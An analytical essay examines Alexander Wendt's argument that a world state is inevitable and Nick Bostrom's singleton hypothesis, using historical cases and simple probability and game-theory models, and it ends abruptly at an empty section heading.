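In his draft of January 2003, Wendt guessed that a world state would take 100 years to form. He changed this to "100–200(?) years" in the version published that December and repeated that range in 2015. No finite period without a world state can refute the claim that one will eventually form, which is why Fischer complains that observers have no way to falsify the theory.

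Even a rough probability would make Wendt's theory testable. Suppose a world state had a 50 per cent chance of forming by 2203 under Wendt's theory, and a 5 per cent chance under a rival theory. An observer who began by thinking the theories equally likely, and who saw no world state by 2203, should lower the probability of Wendt's to about 34 per cent. This would be evidence against the theory but would not refute it.

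Parts of the theory could fail much sooner. If governments that deny people equal recognition lasted as long as governments that grant it, Wendt would lose his main reason for thinking everything short of a world state is unstable. He has partly protected this claim too, by saying that unequal societies can appear stable for long periods because their rulers are strong, or because the people at the bottom have learned to think they deserve no better. In his view, the need for recognition can exist even when nobody feels it. This is reasonable, since some oppressed people do come to accept their position, but it also means that a long-lived empire would not count as evidence against him.

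### Whether people can refuse

Wendt had made his name as one of the founders of constructivism, a school of international relations whose members hold that states' interests and identities depend on ideas and on how states treat one another, and so can change. His best-known phrase is that "anarchy is what states make of it". Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, accused him of abandoning this insight. Shannon argued that, for a constructivist, history may move forwards or backwards, so a world state is possible but never inevitable. He also thought Wendt neglected human choice while still relying on it, since a struggle for recognition consists of people choosing to fight, submit or make peace.

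Wendt had already given much of his answer in the 2003 article, where he argued that people choose the route to a world state and affect how soon it arrives, but that it will emerge whether or not anyone intends it. Member states would lose the freedom to make war alone, but would gain the ability to do things together that no state can do under anarchy. In his reply, *Agency, Teleology and the World State* (2005), he added that thinking about an end state makes people aware of how their daily actions help or hinder it. It also gives them hope, and a belief that groups, like individuals, can decide their own fate. These may be good reasons to think teleologically, but they are not evidence that the end is fixed, since a group that can decide its own fate can also decide against a world state.

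Free choices can add up to a predictable result when there are many of them. Statisticians can forecast the number of weddings fairly well because millions of separate decisions average out. But there are only about 200 states, and a single great power might be able to block a world state by refusing to join. If five great powers each decided once a century, independently and with even odds, whether to join, all five would agree in about 3 per cent of centuries, so the average wait would be 3,200 years. Wendt expects the pressure on them to join to grow, which would improve the odds. His forecast then depends on how strong that pressure becomes, and the predictability of large numbers of choices does little to support it.

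Choices can also close off later ones. E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence* argues that this makes teleology a poor method for studying political institutions. In a standard example from probability, an urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls always settles down, but it can settle anywhere from almost none to almost all, depending largely on the first few draws. Someone who watched only one urn approach 70 per cent red might easily suppose it had been heading there from the start, and Wendt likewise has only one history of the system of states to observe.

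The struggle might also never reach a final stage. Between 2012 and 2022, efforts to reform the United Nations Security Council met resistance from within the Council. If every attempt to strengthen a world authority creates new opponents as well as new supporters, each gain in global authority would renew the conflict.

### The argument Wendt made in 2015

By 2015 Wendt no longer thought his original explanation was enough. He still called a world state inevitable, but said that explaining why it would happen now required arguing that it was desirable. In the new version, costly wars and struggles for recognition lead only to a peaceful world of liberal democracies, each of which keeps the right to use force. A moral contradiction in that world then leads to a world state. Liberals would not tolerate an army that killed hundreds of bystanders while clearing gangs out of Cleveland, yet they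 accept such deaths in foreign wars. Supporters of democracy believe that those who hold power should answer to the people they affect, but Iraqis had no say in the American invasion of their country.

Wendt's 2015 version of the argument makes inevitability harder to defend, because it assumes that liberal democracy will spread everywhere. In 2003 he had criticised liberal forecasts for depending on conditions such as the spread of democracy, and he had left open whether his own theory needed democracy at all. In 2015 he also conceded that nobody could force the United States to join a world state, and said that Americans would have to choose between their national identity and their liberal democratic one. He expects them to choose the second. But people can live with a moral contradiction for a long time. Americans declared in 1776 that all men are created equal, yet they kept slavery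 until 1865, and ending it took a civil war.

### Acting on a belief in the end state

A widely believed forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Wendt suggests that people who expect a world state may come to see their interests in ways that suit one. He advises governments to accept international law and take part in international institutions now, so that they can "get the best deal" in the emerging global constitution. If enough governments followed this advice, Wendt's prediction would itself have made a world state more likely, and the arrival of one would be weaker evidence for the rest of his theory.

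He also warns that the same belief could justify "forcing history along", and even war against those who reject it. He writes that people with such a faith committed some of the worst crimes in history, including those of Nazism and Bolshevism. His theory gives believers a reason for restraint, because it implies that conquest without recognition won't last. But it also allows a conqueror to skip the intermediate stages by recognising the conquered later, which a fanatic could easily take as permission. Wendt's answer is "more 'good' agency", but the people he is worried about usually believe that their own agency is good.

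## Wendt's five stages from war to a world state

Wendt thinks that every way of organising the world short of a world state will eventually break down, for two reasons. People want others to recognise them as independent subjects with rights, and without a world government, weapons keep getting more destructive. His argument needs both reasons, because governments might settle for deterring one another if people didn't want recognition. The struggle for recognition could also go on as a series of bearable wars if weapons didn't become more destructive.

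### The desire for recognition

Wendt takes the idea of a desire for recognition from Hegel, who illustrated it with an imaginary fight. Two people each want the other's recognition, and they fight until one gives in to save his life and becomes the other's slave. The master now has the recognition he fought for, but it is worth nothing to him because it comes from someone he regards as a tool. Recognition has value only when a person of standing gives it freely, so the master can get what he wanted only by treating the slave as an equal.

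In Wendt's account, recognising someone means accepting limits on how one may treat them and owing them reasons for going beyond those limits. What he calls thin recognition is legal standing as an independent person, which is the same for everybody. Thick recognition is respect for what makes a person or group special, such as virtue, success, great-power status or being God's chosen people. Demands for thick recognition never end, whereas the law can settle those for thin recognition. A world state would have to guarantee only thin recognition, provided that people pursued thick recognition without violence.

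Wendt ranks the desire for recognition alongside the desire for physical safety. He argues that soldiers, revolutionaries and suicide bombers die for recognition, while many other people submit to survive. He gives two reasons why an unequal order will not last. The people at the bottom resist, so their rulers must constantly coerce them. The rulers, like Hegel's master, are also dissatisfied with recognition forced from inferiors.

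The second reason is weak. A planter in the American South did not need recognition from the people he enslaved, because he could get all he wanted from other planters. If rulers can get enough recognition from one another, the whole argument depends on how much trouble the people denied it can cause. This becomes important when Wendt turns to the great powers.

Wendt's argument also requires groups to want recognition, since otherwise the struggle would not involve states. In war, people die because of the country they belong to, whatever they have done, so nobody's standing is secure until other groups recognise their group. In Wendt's view, sovereignty is itself a form of unequal recognition, because it lets a state deny foreigners rights that it owes its own citizens.

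It is less clear that a state can want anything. In *The state as person in international theory*, Wendt considers the argument that theories which treat states as persons work so well that it would be a miracle if states were not really persons. He admits that this is hard to reconcile with a state being made up of individual brains. A reply to him, *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), argues that real states probably never act with the unity he describes, and that a state which did would be suspect. Wendt's forecast may only require that citizens and leaders care about their country's standing, as many clearly do. But a government can pursue national glory when its citizens care more about their own survival.

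### Why nuclear weapons are not enough

Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, argued that people need a government because even the weak can kill the strong. He thought states could manage without one because they are much harder to kill than people. According to Wendt, Daniel Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have removed this difference. A missile passes over the frontier and the army that guards it, so a territorial state can no longer protect its people. Individuals escaped this kind of danger by submitting to a common power, and states now have a similar reason to do so.

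Deudney argues more broadly that the best size for a state depends on the weapons of its time. Gunpowder and artillery helped the stronger states of late medieval Europe take territory from weaker ones. When rivals are more evenly matched, better weapons make war more expensive for everyone and cooperation more attractive. Wendt points out that governments tried to organise a common security system after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945.

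Wendt reports two objections from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. The first is that nuclear weapons protect states as well as threaten them. Someone who murders a sleeping rival may get away with it, but a state that attacks a nuclear power should expect to be destroyed in return. Deterrence therefore makes anarchy bearable, and governments may prefer a stand-off, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, to giving up their sovereignty.

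Kavka's second objection is that Hobbes gave people who already have a government a reason to obey it, but this doesn't explain how people without a government could create one. All states might be safer if they all disarmed, but the first to disarm would be at the mercy of the rest. Submitting to a common power doesn't fully solve the problem, because its soldiers and police would still have weapons. They would need a higher power to protect them from one another, and that power would need its own guards, and so on without end.

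Wendt accepts both objections. He also concedes in a note that Deudney's argument has limited force while only a few states have nuclear weapons. He concludes that fear of war cannot unite the world unless people also change their minds about who belongs to their group. He argues that when two parties recognise each other, each comes to depend on the other for its status, and they begin to form a "we". The rulers of Europe did this in 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia made them members of a society with common rules, which they were willing to defend against the Ottoman Empire.

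### From war to mutual aid

Wendt intends his five stages to show how this sense of "we" could spread to everyone. He presents them as problems that the world must solve, usually in this order, but allows that the world may skip some stages or return to earlier ones.

| Stage | Who recognises whom | What upsets it, according to Wendt |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | No one recognises anyone | Conquest or exhaustion |
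| Society of states | States recognise each other, but not each other's citizens | Citizens die in limited wars |
| World society | States also recognise each other's citizens | Victims of attack have no right to help |
| Collective security | As before, with a duty to defend one another | Any state can withdraw |
| World state | Individuals, states and the world state all recognise one another, under enforceable law | Only shocks from outside |

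In a system of states, each state regards the others as enemies without rights. If one of two rivals is much stronger, it conquers the other and goes on to face new rivals. If they are equally strong, they wear each other out until both see that more fighting is pointless, and then agree to recognise each other. Better weapons bring this agreement sooner because they make fighting more destructive.

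This is the best-supported step, since nearly all of today's states recognise nearly all of the others. But it can take a very long time. North and South Korea have had a ceasefire but no peace treaty since 1953. In 2003 Wendt suggested that exhaustion might also lead Israelis and Palestinians to recognise each other, but twenty years later the deadliest war in the history of their conflict began. The large gap in strength between them may be part of the reason.

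Members of a society of states no longer try to abolish one another, but they still fight over provinces and other advantages. Wendt thinks their citizens will grow tired of this. People may accept death in a war for their country's existence, because its survival affects their own standing, but they gain much less from dying to move a border when other states already recognise their country. They therefore press their leaders, who learn to settle disputes peacefully. Wendt notes that this resembles the theory that democracies don't fight each other, but he leaves open whether the pressure requires democracy.

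The pressure has to reach the leaders somehow, and governments have found ways to avoid it. Russia has kept its war in Ukraine going for years by paying recruits well and imprisoning critics. Some citizens also want the wars. Worse weapons need not end fighting either, since governments can respond by keeping their wars small. India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought for four days in May 2025 and then stopped. A society of states that fight occasional limited wars could therefore last much longer than Wendt expects.

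If states gave up war, they would form a world society, in which they settle all disputes peacefully and recognise each other's citizens as well as governments. But a revolution might bring a violent government to power somewhere, and no state would have a duty to help its victims. Wendt imagines two states, A and B, that are at peace and save money because they don't need to guard their common border. If a third state, C, threatens B, A has reason to help, since C's victory would put a hostile army on A's border. Some states see this and form permanent alliances. They survive more often than states that don't, so alliances spread.

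The example gives a stronger reason for neighbours to help each other than for all states to do so. If B is on the other side of the world, its fall may do little harm to A, and A can stay out if a fourth state is likely to help B. The same reasoning could therefore lead to several regional blocs, each united by fear of the others. The example also depends on having an outsider, C, to fear. An alliance of every state would have no permanent outsider, so its members would have less reason to keep contributing.

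Under collective security, the fourth stage, every state treats an attack on one as an attack on all. Wendt sees early signs of this in the Concert of Europe, the survival of NATO after the Cold War, and the coalitions the United States assembled for the Gulf War of 1991 and after the attacks of September 2001. These examples show that states will sometimes defend others even when not in immediate danger themselves. But none of them included the whole world, and the recent ones relied heavily on American power.

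### Making the promise binding

Kant wanted history to stop at about this point, with a peaceful federation that its members were free to leave. He doubted that anyone could enforce laws across the whole planet, thought states would refuse to give up their sovereignty, and feared that a world state would become a tyranny. Wendt answers the first doubt by pointing to modern technology. Realists object that collective security tends to fail when a serious attack comes, because each state leaves the fighting to others. Wendt replies that this assumes states are still selfish, and that such a failure would in any case send the world back to an earlier stage, not forward to a world state.

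Wendt finds two other faults in collective security. First, a member could leave the system, rearm and attack. Kant proposed voluntary disarmament, but that would not prevent a state from rearming later. Second, sovereignty includes the right to decide alone that some outsiders no longer count and may be killed. Even if a state promised never to use this right and kept its promise for a long time, everyone else would still be exposed to a change of mind.

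These faults could just as easily send the world back to an earlier stage, so Wendt gives three reasons why it would move forward. One is the memory of past disasters. The two world wars encouraged European countries to integrate, and he thinks a future disaster, such as a regional nuclear war, could do the same for the whole world. But painful memories don't always have this effect. Many Israelis regard the Holocaust as proof that Jews need their own state and army.

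Wendt next argues that states which already defend each other have no good excuse for refusing to make the duty binding. Refusing would suggest that they wanted to keep the option of breaking their word, which governments that see themselves as civilised and law-abiding would find increasingly hard to justify. But a government that fully intends to help its allies may still refuse because it does not trust anyone else to decide when the duty applies. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 leaves each member to take "such action as it deems necessary" when an ally is attacked, and in more than 75 years the allies have not replaced this with a binding command.

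Wendt admits that these two reasons only weaken resistance to a world state. He gives more weight to a third reason, that recognition at someone else's discretion is a kind of charity. To be fully recognised is to have a right that others must respect, and a right is secure only if somebody can enforce it. Wendt concludes that people will keep struggling until a world state guarantees their standing.

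Canada's recent experience supports part of this. For most of the past century, few Canadians worried that they had no enforceable protection against the United States. In late 2024 Donald Trump, then president-elect, began to talk of making Canada the fifty-first American state, and Canadians discovered how much they had depended on their neighbour's goodwill. But their government responded by raising military spending and looking for other trading partners, not by seeking a common authority over both countries. A threat to recognition can lead people to value their sovereignty more.

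Wendt's standard for secure recognition is also a problem, because no government can guarantee rights absolutely. The soldiers and judges who enforce them could change their minds, as they have in many coups and civil wars. This is the problem of guarding the guards, which Wendt himself raised against Hobbes. If recognition has to be perfectly secure, a world state would fail the test too, and the struggle would continue inside it. If reasonably secure recognition is enough, a long-standing system of collective security might provide it without a world state. Wendt could reply that enforcement makes rights much safer even if it can't make them certain. That is probably true, but then whether states take the last step to a world state depends on how much extra safety they would gain and what they would give up.

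### What the great powers would gain

This calculation is hardest for the great powers, which Wendt calls "arguably the greatest hurdle to world state formation". Weak states and individuals have little to lose from a law that binds everyone, so he expects them to provide most of the pressure for it. The great powers have more to lose because they are safer, can treat others much as they like, and protect their wealth by restricting immigration. In 2003 he saw American resistance to binding international commitments as a symptom of this reluctance.

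Wendt expects the great powers' advantages to erode. Destructive weapons will spread until small states and private groups can seriously threaten the strongest countries. He cites North Korea and al-Qaeda as examples. Smaller powers may also federate into new great powers and start arms races with the old ones. The great powers will then have to choose between a world of growing threats and one in which everyone has the recognition they want, and Wendt thinks the second is clearly the rational choice.

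However, Wendt leaves out the usual ways strong states deal with threats from weaker ones, which are to repress, deter or disarm them. A world state becomes the rational choice for strong states only if all of these would leave them worse off than joining it would.

A made-up example shows the difference this makes. Suppose a great power faces a 2 per cent chance each year of an attack by a weaker enemy, and an attack would do 1,000 units of damage. Its expected loss is 20 units a year. Suppose also that it values its sovereignty at 10 units a year, and that joining a world state would remove the threat completely. If its only options are to join or to accept the risk, it should join. But if it can cut the chance of attack to 0.5 per cent by spending 3 units a year on repression, its expected loss falls to 5 units, or 8 including the repression, and it should keep its sovereignty. Wendt's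 argument works only if the threat keeps growing even after the great powers have taken the best precautions available.

His own examples show great powers taking such precautions. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States invaded Afghanistan, hunted al-Qaeda's leaders for years and tightened security at home, but no American government offered to put its army under a world authority. The campaign was extremely expensive and the Taliban eventually returned to power, but al-Qaeda has not carried out another attack on that scale in America.

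Such an offer probably would not have satisfied al-Qaeda. *What's Wrong With a World State* (Burns 2015), a reply to Wendt at a public debate, cites a speech by Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, who condemned democracy because it separates religion from the state and treated religious toleration as a crime. Burns objects to scholars who interpret such statements as a disguised plea for mutual recognition. Wendt could classify Zarqawi's aims as a demand for thick recognition, but a world state that granted everyone equal standing would refuse that demand.

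North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Since then the United States has used its own arsenal to deter the North and sanctions to weaken it. North Korean leader Kim Jong Un gained some recognition when President Trump met him three times in 2018 and 2019. Those meetings fit Wendt's claim that dangerous weapons force the strong to take notice of the weak, but neither country gave up any sovereignty.

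Powerful states have also tried to stop weapons from spreading. Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers and forbids its other members to build nuclear weapons. Nearly every country has joined, although the five have never carried out the disarmament the treaty calls for. This legal form of unequal recognition has lasted since the treaty took effect in 1970. Eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine states have nuclear weapons.

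Wendt could say that none of these methods will work forever. Deterrence does little against a group with no territory, and a future weapon might be so cheap that nobody could keep it from spreading. If a few dozen people could destroy a city, the great powers would certainly want much closer control over what happened in other countries. They might well agree on a global system of inspection and policing, but they could run it themselves, as they largely run the present system, without letting anyone inspect or police them. Recognising the weak as equals would reduce the danger only insofar as the attackers wanted equality.

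The spread of nuclear weapons also weakens small states' motive to push for a world state. Wendt expects them to do so because they are vulnerable, and a nuclear weapon makes its owner less vulnerable. North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, guards its sovereignty as jealously as any country. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances that Russia later broke. This strongly supports Wendt's view that promises are not enough, but other small states are more likely to conclude that they should keep whatever weapons they have.

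If small states did federate, they would become large enough to deter the existing great powers, and would then have the same reasons as those powers to stay independent. The result could be a world of five or six armed federations, and Wendt gives no good reason why they should merge into one.

### Despotism, nationalism and the missing outsider

Even if the great powers did join, a world state might later fall apart, and the system would then have no end point. Kant expected this. He wrote that laws lose their force as the territory they cover grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred separate states, even if they might go to war.

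Wendt replies that a world state that denied its people equal standing would be an empire, and so would not be the end state he predicts. He thinks a state founded on equal recognition is unlikely to become despotic. He acknowledges that each citizen would have very little say in a government of billions, but points out that large democracies already cope with this through elected representatives and local self-government. He adds that anarchy is hardly more accountable, since the United States answered to no one for the civilians it killed in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

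The comparison with anarchy is a good argument for wanting a world state, but it doesn't show that one would last. Burns objects that technology can spread messages across a continent without turning the people there into a community, and that it would also help a despotic government watch them. Equal standing at the start might not last, since Germany's republic had equal citizenship and still gave way to Nazi rule within fifteen years. Koenig-Archibugi, in *The Universal Republic*, uses evidence from political science to argue that a democratic world state is achievable and could endure without becoming a global tyranny. If he is right, Kant was too pessimistic, but the claim that a lasting world republic is possible is much weaker than Wendt's claim that one is inevitable.

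Nationalism is another threat to a world state. Wendt expects new states to appear, since he thinks peoples must win recognition before they can freely unite. This explains why unity might require independence first, but not why nations would stay satisfied once they had joined. In Scotland's 2014 referendum, 45 per cent of voters chose to leave the United Kingdom, even though Scots had the same legal rights as everyone else in it.

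Wendt would probably regard the Scottish vote as a success, because a struggle for thick recognition was carried out peacefully and lawfully. But the British government had agreed to let Scotland leave if a majority voted for it. A world state that made the same promise could lose its monopoly on force through a vote, while one that refused would have to hold some of its members against their will, and Wendt says that recognition imposed by force is not really recognition. He distinguishes a world state from collective security by its power to prevent secession, yet he admits that force can only buy time.

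Wendt raises the last threat himself. If every self needs someone else to recognise it, a world state seems to need an outsider, and there would be none. He answers that its own members could recognise it, as citizens do in existing states, and that it could define itself against the past. Part of Germany's identity today comes from its difference from the Nazi state, and a world state's identity could likewise come from its difference from the anarchy that preceded it.

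The first half of this answer seems enough to account for recognition, since a government whose citizens accept it does not obviously need a foreigner's approval. The second half explains loyalty less convincingly. Germany also has neighbours, and memories of anarchy would fade as the people who had lived through it died. Wendt's example of states becoming a "we" is Europe in 1648, but the Europeans had the Ottomans to unite against. Turchin and Gavrilets expected a world state to split for lack of such an enemy, and Wendt doesn't really show that a memory can take an enemy's place.

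### Whether people need separate states

Burns thinks nations foster virtues that no world state could. He argues that people learn courage, honesty and self-sacrifice by growing up within a particular tradition that they revere, and that they can't govern themselves without these habits. He recalls Winston Churchill's speech of June 1940, which called on the British to make the coming battle their finest hour, and says that a world state would leave no occasion for such deeds. Wendt promises that groups could keep their differences, but Burns answers that these would matter about as much as flavours of ice cream, because people who truly believe in a way of life can't treat it as one option among many.

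Burns says the evidence doesn't support Wendt's claim of inevitability, but he chose to argue only about whether a world state would be good. His argument still affects the forecast, because if people care more about their own traditions than about equal standing with strangers, they will resist a world state. The struggle for recognition that Wendt describes will then produce defenders of the nation as well as supporters of a world state.

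He exaggerates how much a group loses when it gives up the right to make war. Bavarians, Texans and the Swiss cantons have kept strong identities without that right. He bases his warnings about intrusive government on hate speech laws in Britain and Canada and on the crimes of the Soviet Union and Maoist China. All four were sovereign states, so these examples don't show that a world state would be any worse.

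Scholars of Hegel disagree about whether his theory leads to a world state. In *Freedom, the State, and War*, Lee describes a rival to Wendt's reading that he finds in the work of Thom Brooks and Ido Geiger. This reading applies Hegel's story of the master and the slave to individuals and local groups. It treats states' own struggles for recognition as irrelevant and Hegel's views on international politics as too dated to be useful. If this reading is right, people might win the standing they want through social movements and international courts while states remain separate. For example, the European Court of Human Rights hears complaints from individuals in 46 countries that have no common army or government.

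Lee rejects this reading and Wendt's too. He argues that for Hegel, people become free through particular institutions that reconcile their rights with their welfare, and that only a state with boundaries can provide these. The better a state does this for its own citizens, the more sharply it sets itself apart from other states, which would lead to more rivalry between them. A long peace at home may even make a state quicker to take offence abroad.

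*A Hegelian realist constructivist account of war, identity, and state formation* offers a similar interpretation, stressing Hegel's belief that war binds a nation together and calling Wendt's conclusion non-Hegelian. It also cites Hegel's remark that the owl of Minerva, his symbol for philosophy, spreads its wings only at dusk. He meant that philosophy explains events after they have happened, so he would have been wary of any forecast.

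Wendt never claimed to follow Hegel closely. In his January 2003 draft, he wrote that Hegel's struggle takes place between individuals. In the published article, he said that Hegel's states also seek recognition but remain self-sufficient. He then argued that modern weapons have destroyed this self-sufficiency in a way Hegel could not have foreseen. This is a reasonable use of an old theory, and Wendt's account of world politics could be right even if he misreads Hegel.

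The Nordic countries fit neither Hegel's nor Wendt's expectations. They fought one another for centuries but have not since 1814. By Hegel's standards they are among the most successful states in the world, with citizens who largely trust their institutions, and they have not become more hostile to each other as a result. Their citizens can live and work in one another's countries, and since 2024 all five have belonged to the same military alliance. They have met most of the conditions that Wendt thinks should lead states to merge. Yet Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905, talks on a Scandinavian defence union failed in 1949, and the five show little sign today of wanting a common state.

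## Bostrom's singleton hypothesis

Wendt's argument depends on people everywhere wanting equal standing and accepting a common government, while Bostrom's depends on neither, since a singleton could be a dictatorship or a machine. Bostrom also makes a weaker claim, calling the singleton hypothesis "an open question" that he thinks is only "more likely true than not". That could mean a probability of just 51 per cent, so it is wrong to count him among those who think unification is inevitable.

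Bostrom gives his reasons for the hypothesis in about a page. He argues that political units have grown throughout history, that a technological breakthrough might give one group an unbeatable lead, that people may increasingly need a singleton to solve global problems, and that a singleton might last forever once it existed. These reasons are largely separate, and some are much better than others.

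### Wright's theory of cooperation

Bostrom relies on *Nonzero*, a book by the journalist Robert Wright, to explain the growth of political units. Wright explains this growth mainly by mutual gain, whereas Carneiro explained it by war. In a zero-sum game, such as tennis, one player wins only what the other loses, but in a non-zero-sum game the players can gain or lose together. Wright's example is the crew of Apollo 13, who would either all get home or all die.

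In the book's introduction, republished by KurzweilAI as *The Storm Before the Calm* (2001), Wright traces a pattern back at least 15,000 years. A new technology lets people gain by cooperating in new ways, and they develop the social arrangements to do so. According to a Carnegie Endowment summary (2001) of a talk by Wright, the Shoshone, a Native American people, hunted rabbits with large nets that required a division of labour. Boats, roads and writing later let people make deals with distant strangers. War also helped, because a common enemy gave people a reason to cooperate at home.

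Wright says this outcome is not literally inevitable, but that its chances are "very, very high". He compares humanity to a poppy seed, which becomes a poppy unless something destroys it. The comparison has the same weakness as Wendt's comparison to an embryo, since every poppy seed comes from a long line of plants that flowered.

Wright's theory predicts more cooperation, but not necessarily a single authority. In *Two Years Later, a Thousand Years Ago* (2003), he writes that governance "needn't come in the form of a full-fledged state", and cites the Hanseatic League, which merchants in medieval German cities formed to fight off pirates. His modern examples are the World Health Organization and arrangements for policing nuclear weapons. He wants governments to accept international inspectors, which would mean giving up some sovereignty but staying in charge of their countries.

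In "Evolution's Hidden Purpose," his review of the book in *The Wilson Quarterly*, Francis Fukuyama accepts that history has a direction but objects that most games have several stable outcomes. A dictatorship and a democracy can both supply the public services people need. Societies can also get stuck with an outcome that is bad for everyone.

A simple game shows when cooperation needs an authority. Suppose two countries sign a treaty to limit their weapons. Each gains 3 units in a year when both keep the treaty and 1 unit in a year when both cheat. If only one cheats, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. In any single year, a country gains more by cheating, whatever the other does.

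Now suppose that each country keeps the treaty until the other cheats, and cheats forever afterwards. Let *w* be the chance that they will still be dealing with each other a year later. Keeping the treaty is worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total, and cheating is worth 5 in the first year and 1 in each later year. Keeping it is at least as good when

3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

which simplifies to *w* ≥ ½. Two countries that will probably go on dealing with each other can therefore keep the treaty without anyone above them. They could also both cheat forever, which is equally stable and illustrates Fukuyama's objection.

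The calculation fails if cheating can end the game, because a country that secretly builds a weapon capable of destroying or disarming its rival need not fear retaliation in later years. Wright's reasoning supports a single authority for dangers of this kind, but for trade, disease control and most other matters it supports treaties at least as well.

The trend is also ambiguous. Assadi observes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that life has developed larger units, from single cells to animals to ant colonies and wolf packs, much as human societies have. But no organism since the beginning of life has included all the others, and no state has ever ruled the whole world. A forecaster could therefore extend the trend to larger competitors instead of a single winner.

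*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) is warier of extrapolation, arguing that billions of years of evolutionary progress don't show that progress will continue. Part of that progress may have been luck, and only planets where life was lucky have anyone on them to notice. Bostrom adds that a trend can stop even if it was almost bound to happen. Yet the same paper calls a singleton the "logical culmination" of the trend towards political integration, if that trend continues. Luck of this sort matters less for politics, because people would still be around to study history if they had never formed large states, but the trend towards political integration could still stop even if it was almost bound to happen.

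### A lead that others cannot close

Bostrom's second reason, which does not depend on the trend, is that one group might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or in molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom). That group could then use its superior technology to stop everyone else from catching up, especially in the technologies its security depended on.

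Past leads did not produce a singleton. Assadi says that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. Britain acquired the largest empire in history, but it could not stop Germany and the United States from industrialising too. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It probably had a better chance than Britain of imposing its will on everyone, but it did not go to war to prevent the Soviet Union from building a bomb. So to produce a singleton, a lead has to be large and hard to copy, and its holder has to be willing to use it.

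A future lead could still be different. Assadi imagines one nuclear power learning to block missiles while the rest cannot. That power could threaten the others without fear of retaliation, which would remove the main obstacle to conquest among the great powers. If several countries acquired the defence at about the same time, the advantage would instead go to whoever had the strongest conventional forces. Bostrom does not estimate how likely any such lead is, but his argument shows that a singleton could form quickly, even in a world that had been growing more divided.

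### Demand for a singleton

Bostrom also lists problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. They could waste resources on arms races, destroy themselves in a war, or race to seize resources in space. A single group with a decisive lead might keep almost everything for itself, whereas a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. Bostrom thinks support for a singleton could increase as these problems become more obvious, especially after a catastrophe. He notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars.

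These examples support him only in part, since neither organisation could overrule a determined great power. The response to Covid-19, which killed millions, was weaker still. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, but specified that the organisation could not order any country to impose lockdowns or other measures. Wright predicted that nuclear or biological terrorism would eventually persuade even reluctant governments to cooperate. He may be right, but governments can cooperate after a disaster without agreeing to take orders from a world body.

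Governments can also agree on demanding policies without a common ruler. According to an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, 140 governments have endorsed a minimum tax of 15 per cent on multinational firms. In 2025, however, the United States persuaded the other large Western economies to exempt American companies from the tax's main provisions, a concession that a singleton would not have had to make.

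Assadi draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people manage shared resources without state supervision. In Alanya, Turkey, in the 1970s, fishers divided the sea into numbered places, drew lots for their starting positions and moved along one place each day. They policed the system themselves. Assadi's global example is the successful campaign to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Fishers can easily see who is in their place, and making banned chemicals leaves traces in the air. Weapons research is easier to hide, so the demand for a single authority is probably strongest there, although governments are also least willing to accept one.

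### What "eventually" requires

Bostrom's hypothesis is that a singleton will form "eventually". How much more likely the open date makes this depends on how the chance of forming a singleton changes over time and on whether a singleton lasts once formed. The table gives the probability that a singleton exists at various dates under four assumptions.

| Assumption | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | In the long run |
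|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% chance each year, and it lasts forever | 10% | 63% | Approaches 100% |
| 0.1% a year at first, halving every century, and it lasts forever | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| 10% in the first century, a half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on, and it lasts forever | 10% | 26% | Approaches 100% |
| 0.1% chance each year, with a 0.2% yearly chance of collapse | 9% | 32% | 33% |

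In the second row, the yearly chances add up to 0.1 in the first century, 0.05 in the second and 0.025 in the third. Their total never exceeds 0.2, however long the period. When yearly chances are small and add up to *S*, the probability that the event ever happens is about 1 − e^(−*S*), which here is 18 per cent.

A singleton is bound to form only if the total grows without limit. It does in the first and third rows, even though the chance in the third shrinks towards zero. But growth in the third row is so slow that saying a singleton will "eventually" form has no practical meaning. The probability passes one half only after tens of thousands of years and takes about 500 billion years to reach 90 per cent, long after the sun has died.

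In the last row, the world repeatedly goes without a singleton for an average of 1,000 years and then has one for an average of 500, so it spends a third of its time in one. Wilkinson's averages, about 200 years for united empires and 380 for systems of competing states, give almost the same fraction, 34 per cent.

A singleton would almost certainly form at some point under the assumptions in the last row, so the hypothesis would technically be true. But by definition, a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, so a world government that rebels overthrew after 200 years was arguably never one. A singleton that strictly meets this definition is much more likely to last, but also harder to create. It might still lose its power gradually, or choose to dissolve itself.

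Bostrom's reasons come closest to the second row. A decisive lead is most likely while technology is changing quickly. If inventors eventually run out of major discoveries, rivals will have time to catch up and nobody will be able to pull ahead again. Demand for a singleton could keep the yearly chance of one higher for longer, but that demand would fall if treaties solved the worst problems. The chance would stay constant only if something kept creating new opportunities for unification forever, and Bostrom doesn't identify anything that would.

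If the chance halves every century, it has to start at about 0.35 per cent a year, or about 29 per cent over the first century, for the hypothesis to be more likely true than not. Someone who thinks that 29 per cent is far too high should reject Bostrom's conclusion, despite his appeal to unlimited time, unless they expect the chance to fall more slowly or to rise first.

Bostrom's fourth reason, that a singleton might be "perpetually stable", rules out the last row if it is correct. But stability does not make a singleton more likely to form, and could make it less likely, because people have more reason to resist something they could never undo.

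### How much counts as a singleton

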